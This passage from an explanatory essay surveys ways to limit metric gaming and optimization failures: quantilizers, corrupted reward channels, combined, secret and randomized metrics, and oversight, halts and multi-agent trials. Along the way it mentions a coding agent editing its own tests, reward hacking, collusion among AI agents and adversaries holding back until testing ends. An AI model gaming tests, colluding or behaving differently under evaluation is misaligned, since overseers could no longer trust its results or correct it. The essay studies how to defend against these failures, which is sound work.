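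All these methods restrain an agent's own optimization. Manheim expects quantilizers to help prevent an agent from exploiting others or over-optimizing by accident, but not to protect it from being exploited or from failures of the whole system. A quantilizer's guarantee is relative to its base distribution, which an opponent may be able to influence. In the goal-poisoning example, an opponent planted half the options. If there were many options in the same proportions, planted ones would make up about 95% of the top tenth, so a quantilizer picking from that group would nearly always choose badly.

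*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) shows that choosing at random offers some protection if the opponent can corrupt only a few options. Suppose 100 situations each appear to offer a reward of at least 0.8, but up to ten of them are corrupt and have a true reward of zero. Picking one of the 100 at random yields at least 0.72 on average, while a maximizer might choose a corrupt one every time. If the opponent can add another 900 corrupt situations, the guaranteed average falls to about 0.07.

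Restraint also does not prevent accidental steering if each agent keeps to a limit that is safe only when it acts alone. But identical agents could avoid crowding onto the same road or server by each choosing independently at random. In a competitive market, a firm that limits its agent's optimization may lose customers to one that does not.

### Measures that are harder to game

Manheim's paper on metrics recommends combining several measures, partly because gaming one may lower another. The benefit depends on whether the measures' errors are independent. In the interview example, averaging four interviews with independent errors would reduce the variance of the noise from 1 to 0.25 and raise the expected ability at the cutoff from 2.00 to 2.53. If the same rehearsed answers impress all four interviewers, their errors are identical and the expected ability stays at 2.00. Manheim notes that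 testing pupils in more subjects does not help if they cheat on every test.

Even a rough measure can help if it covers something the evaluation didn't measure before. The coding agent that followed its evaluation most closely had a total quality 21% below the ideal. If the evaluation also measured maintainability and gave it half the weight of passing tests, the gap would shrink to 4%.

Campbell also assumed that several imperfect indicators would be safer than one, but he acknowledged that V. F. Ridgway had doubted this in 1956. Recent research on AI training supports Ridgway's doubt. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) criticizes methods that add up several rewards and push the output for every prompt towards the same total. Suppose this target is 10, and honest improvement can achieve 9 for one prompt but only 6 for another. Once the second output reaches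 6, training still pushes for a higher score, which can now come only from exploiting errors in the rewards. Adding more measures to the total would not remove this pressure.

A regulator can also keep its metric secret. Manheim expects this to work best when the metric is used only once, because people can work it out from who is rewarded. ICML's hidden text was one such secret check. AI agents can adapt quickly to a hidden metric, as the sellers in the tool market did without seeing the buyers' questions. If developers use a secret test as the reward in training, each update can fit the model more closely to that test.

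Randomizing the metric makes it harder to game, just as bluffing at random makes a poker player harder to read. If a school draws lots after the lessons to decide which of five topics to test, drilling pupils on one topic raises their scores only a fifth of the time. Manheim warns that participants may find random metrics unfair and become less motivated.

The regulator can instead decide part of the metric afterwards, for example by discarding a measure that people have clearly gamed. Announcing this possibility in advance gives people a reason not to game the measure, but it also gives whoever decides discretion that they may abuse. Auditors can also check later for results that the metric missed. A company can detect overly aggressive selling from a fall in repeat purchases, and in Wahi's case, the separate precision figure showed that the judge's approval did not reflect better work.

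Regulators can also set a standard to meet instead of a score to maximize. Salespeople who earn a bonus for reaching a target have less reason to steal credit from colleagues once they have reached it. But people may still game the standard, as the hospital departments did with the six-month limit. A limit can also become a target. Manheim cites the safety specialist Steven Shorrock, who observed that airlines schedule crews close to the legal maximum of working hours. This may leave crews more overworked than before the rule.

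Updating the measure also helps. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the last.

Better measures mainly address noise, extremal errors and gaming by the people or systems under evaluation. They can also prevent some coordination failures, for example if a funder rewards the two laboratories for their total output. No metric can stop an intruder from rewriting the scores, so preventing that requires ordinary computer security.

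### Watchdogs, halts and trials

Campbell wanted researchers to study how people discover corrupted indicators, and then to build the same safeguards into new programmes. He pointed to the outside evaluator in Texarkana and to a later experiment in Seattle, where the teachers' union acted as the watchdog. A union presumably has its own reasons to look for faults in outside contractors' work, which makes it persistent but not impartial.

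Campbell also wanted evaluators to judge only programmes, never individual administrators or clients. People whose careers depend on an evaluation have the motive and the power to sabotage it. Judging only programmes reduces the pressure on the indicator without changing the indicator.

Outside oversight has also worked in recent experiments with AI agents, against collusion and in teams that wrote consulting proposals. An outsider can keep sole control of the tests, so that an agent cannot edit them as the electricity company's coding agent did.

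A regulator that waits for signs of trouble will always act late. Conant and Ashby distinguish between control that responds to errors and control that responds to their causes. When a cow's blood cools, its brain triggers more heat production. Nerves in the skin detect cold air sooner, so the body can respond before the blood cools. Control that responds to causes could in principle remove all variation, which control that relies on errors can never do.

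Market halts also respond to errors, as the five-second stop in E-Mini trading did in 2010. A halt stops buyers and sellers at the same time, which can break a feedback loop, so it suits some cases of accidental steering.

Extra time also helped the AI agents that placed group orders and those that chose between servers. But only a sudden event triggers a halt, so steadily high prices and the slow decline of methods in the simulated laboratories would not. Traders who expect a halt may also rush to sell before it starts.

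Developers could find some problems earlier by testing groups of agents before releasing them. The failures with the roads, servers and shared budgets would not have appeared in tests of a single agent. The tests also have to resemble real use closely, because adding two sellers to a market or one warning on the roads changed the results greatly.

Testing every combination of agents is rarely practical. Ten models can form 715 markets of four sellers, so testing each market 20 times, as Lee did, would take 14,300 runs for a single prompt. Even then, a failure that occurs in one run out of a hundred would have an 82% chance of being missed in a given market.

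Trials are less reliable against an opponent because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, adversaries have reason to hold back until testing is over. Developers can train their own attackers, but when the Go researchers did this, it gave little protection against new attackers. Group trials are therefore better suited to accidental steering and coordination failures, where no agent benefits from hiding the problem.

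Manheim doubts that anything short of a recall could stop exploitation once vulnerable systems are in use. Retraining KataGo after its release did stop the original attack, though not later ones.
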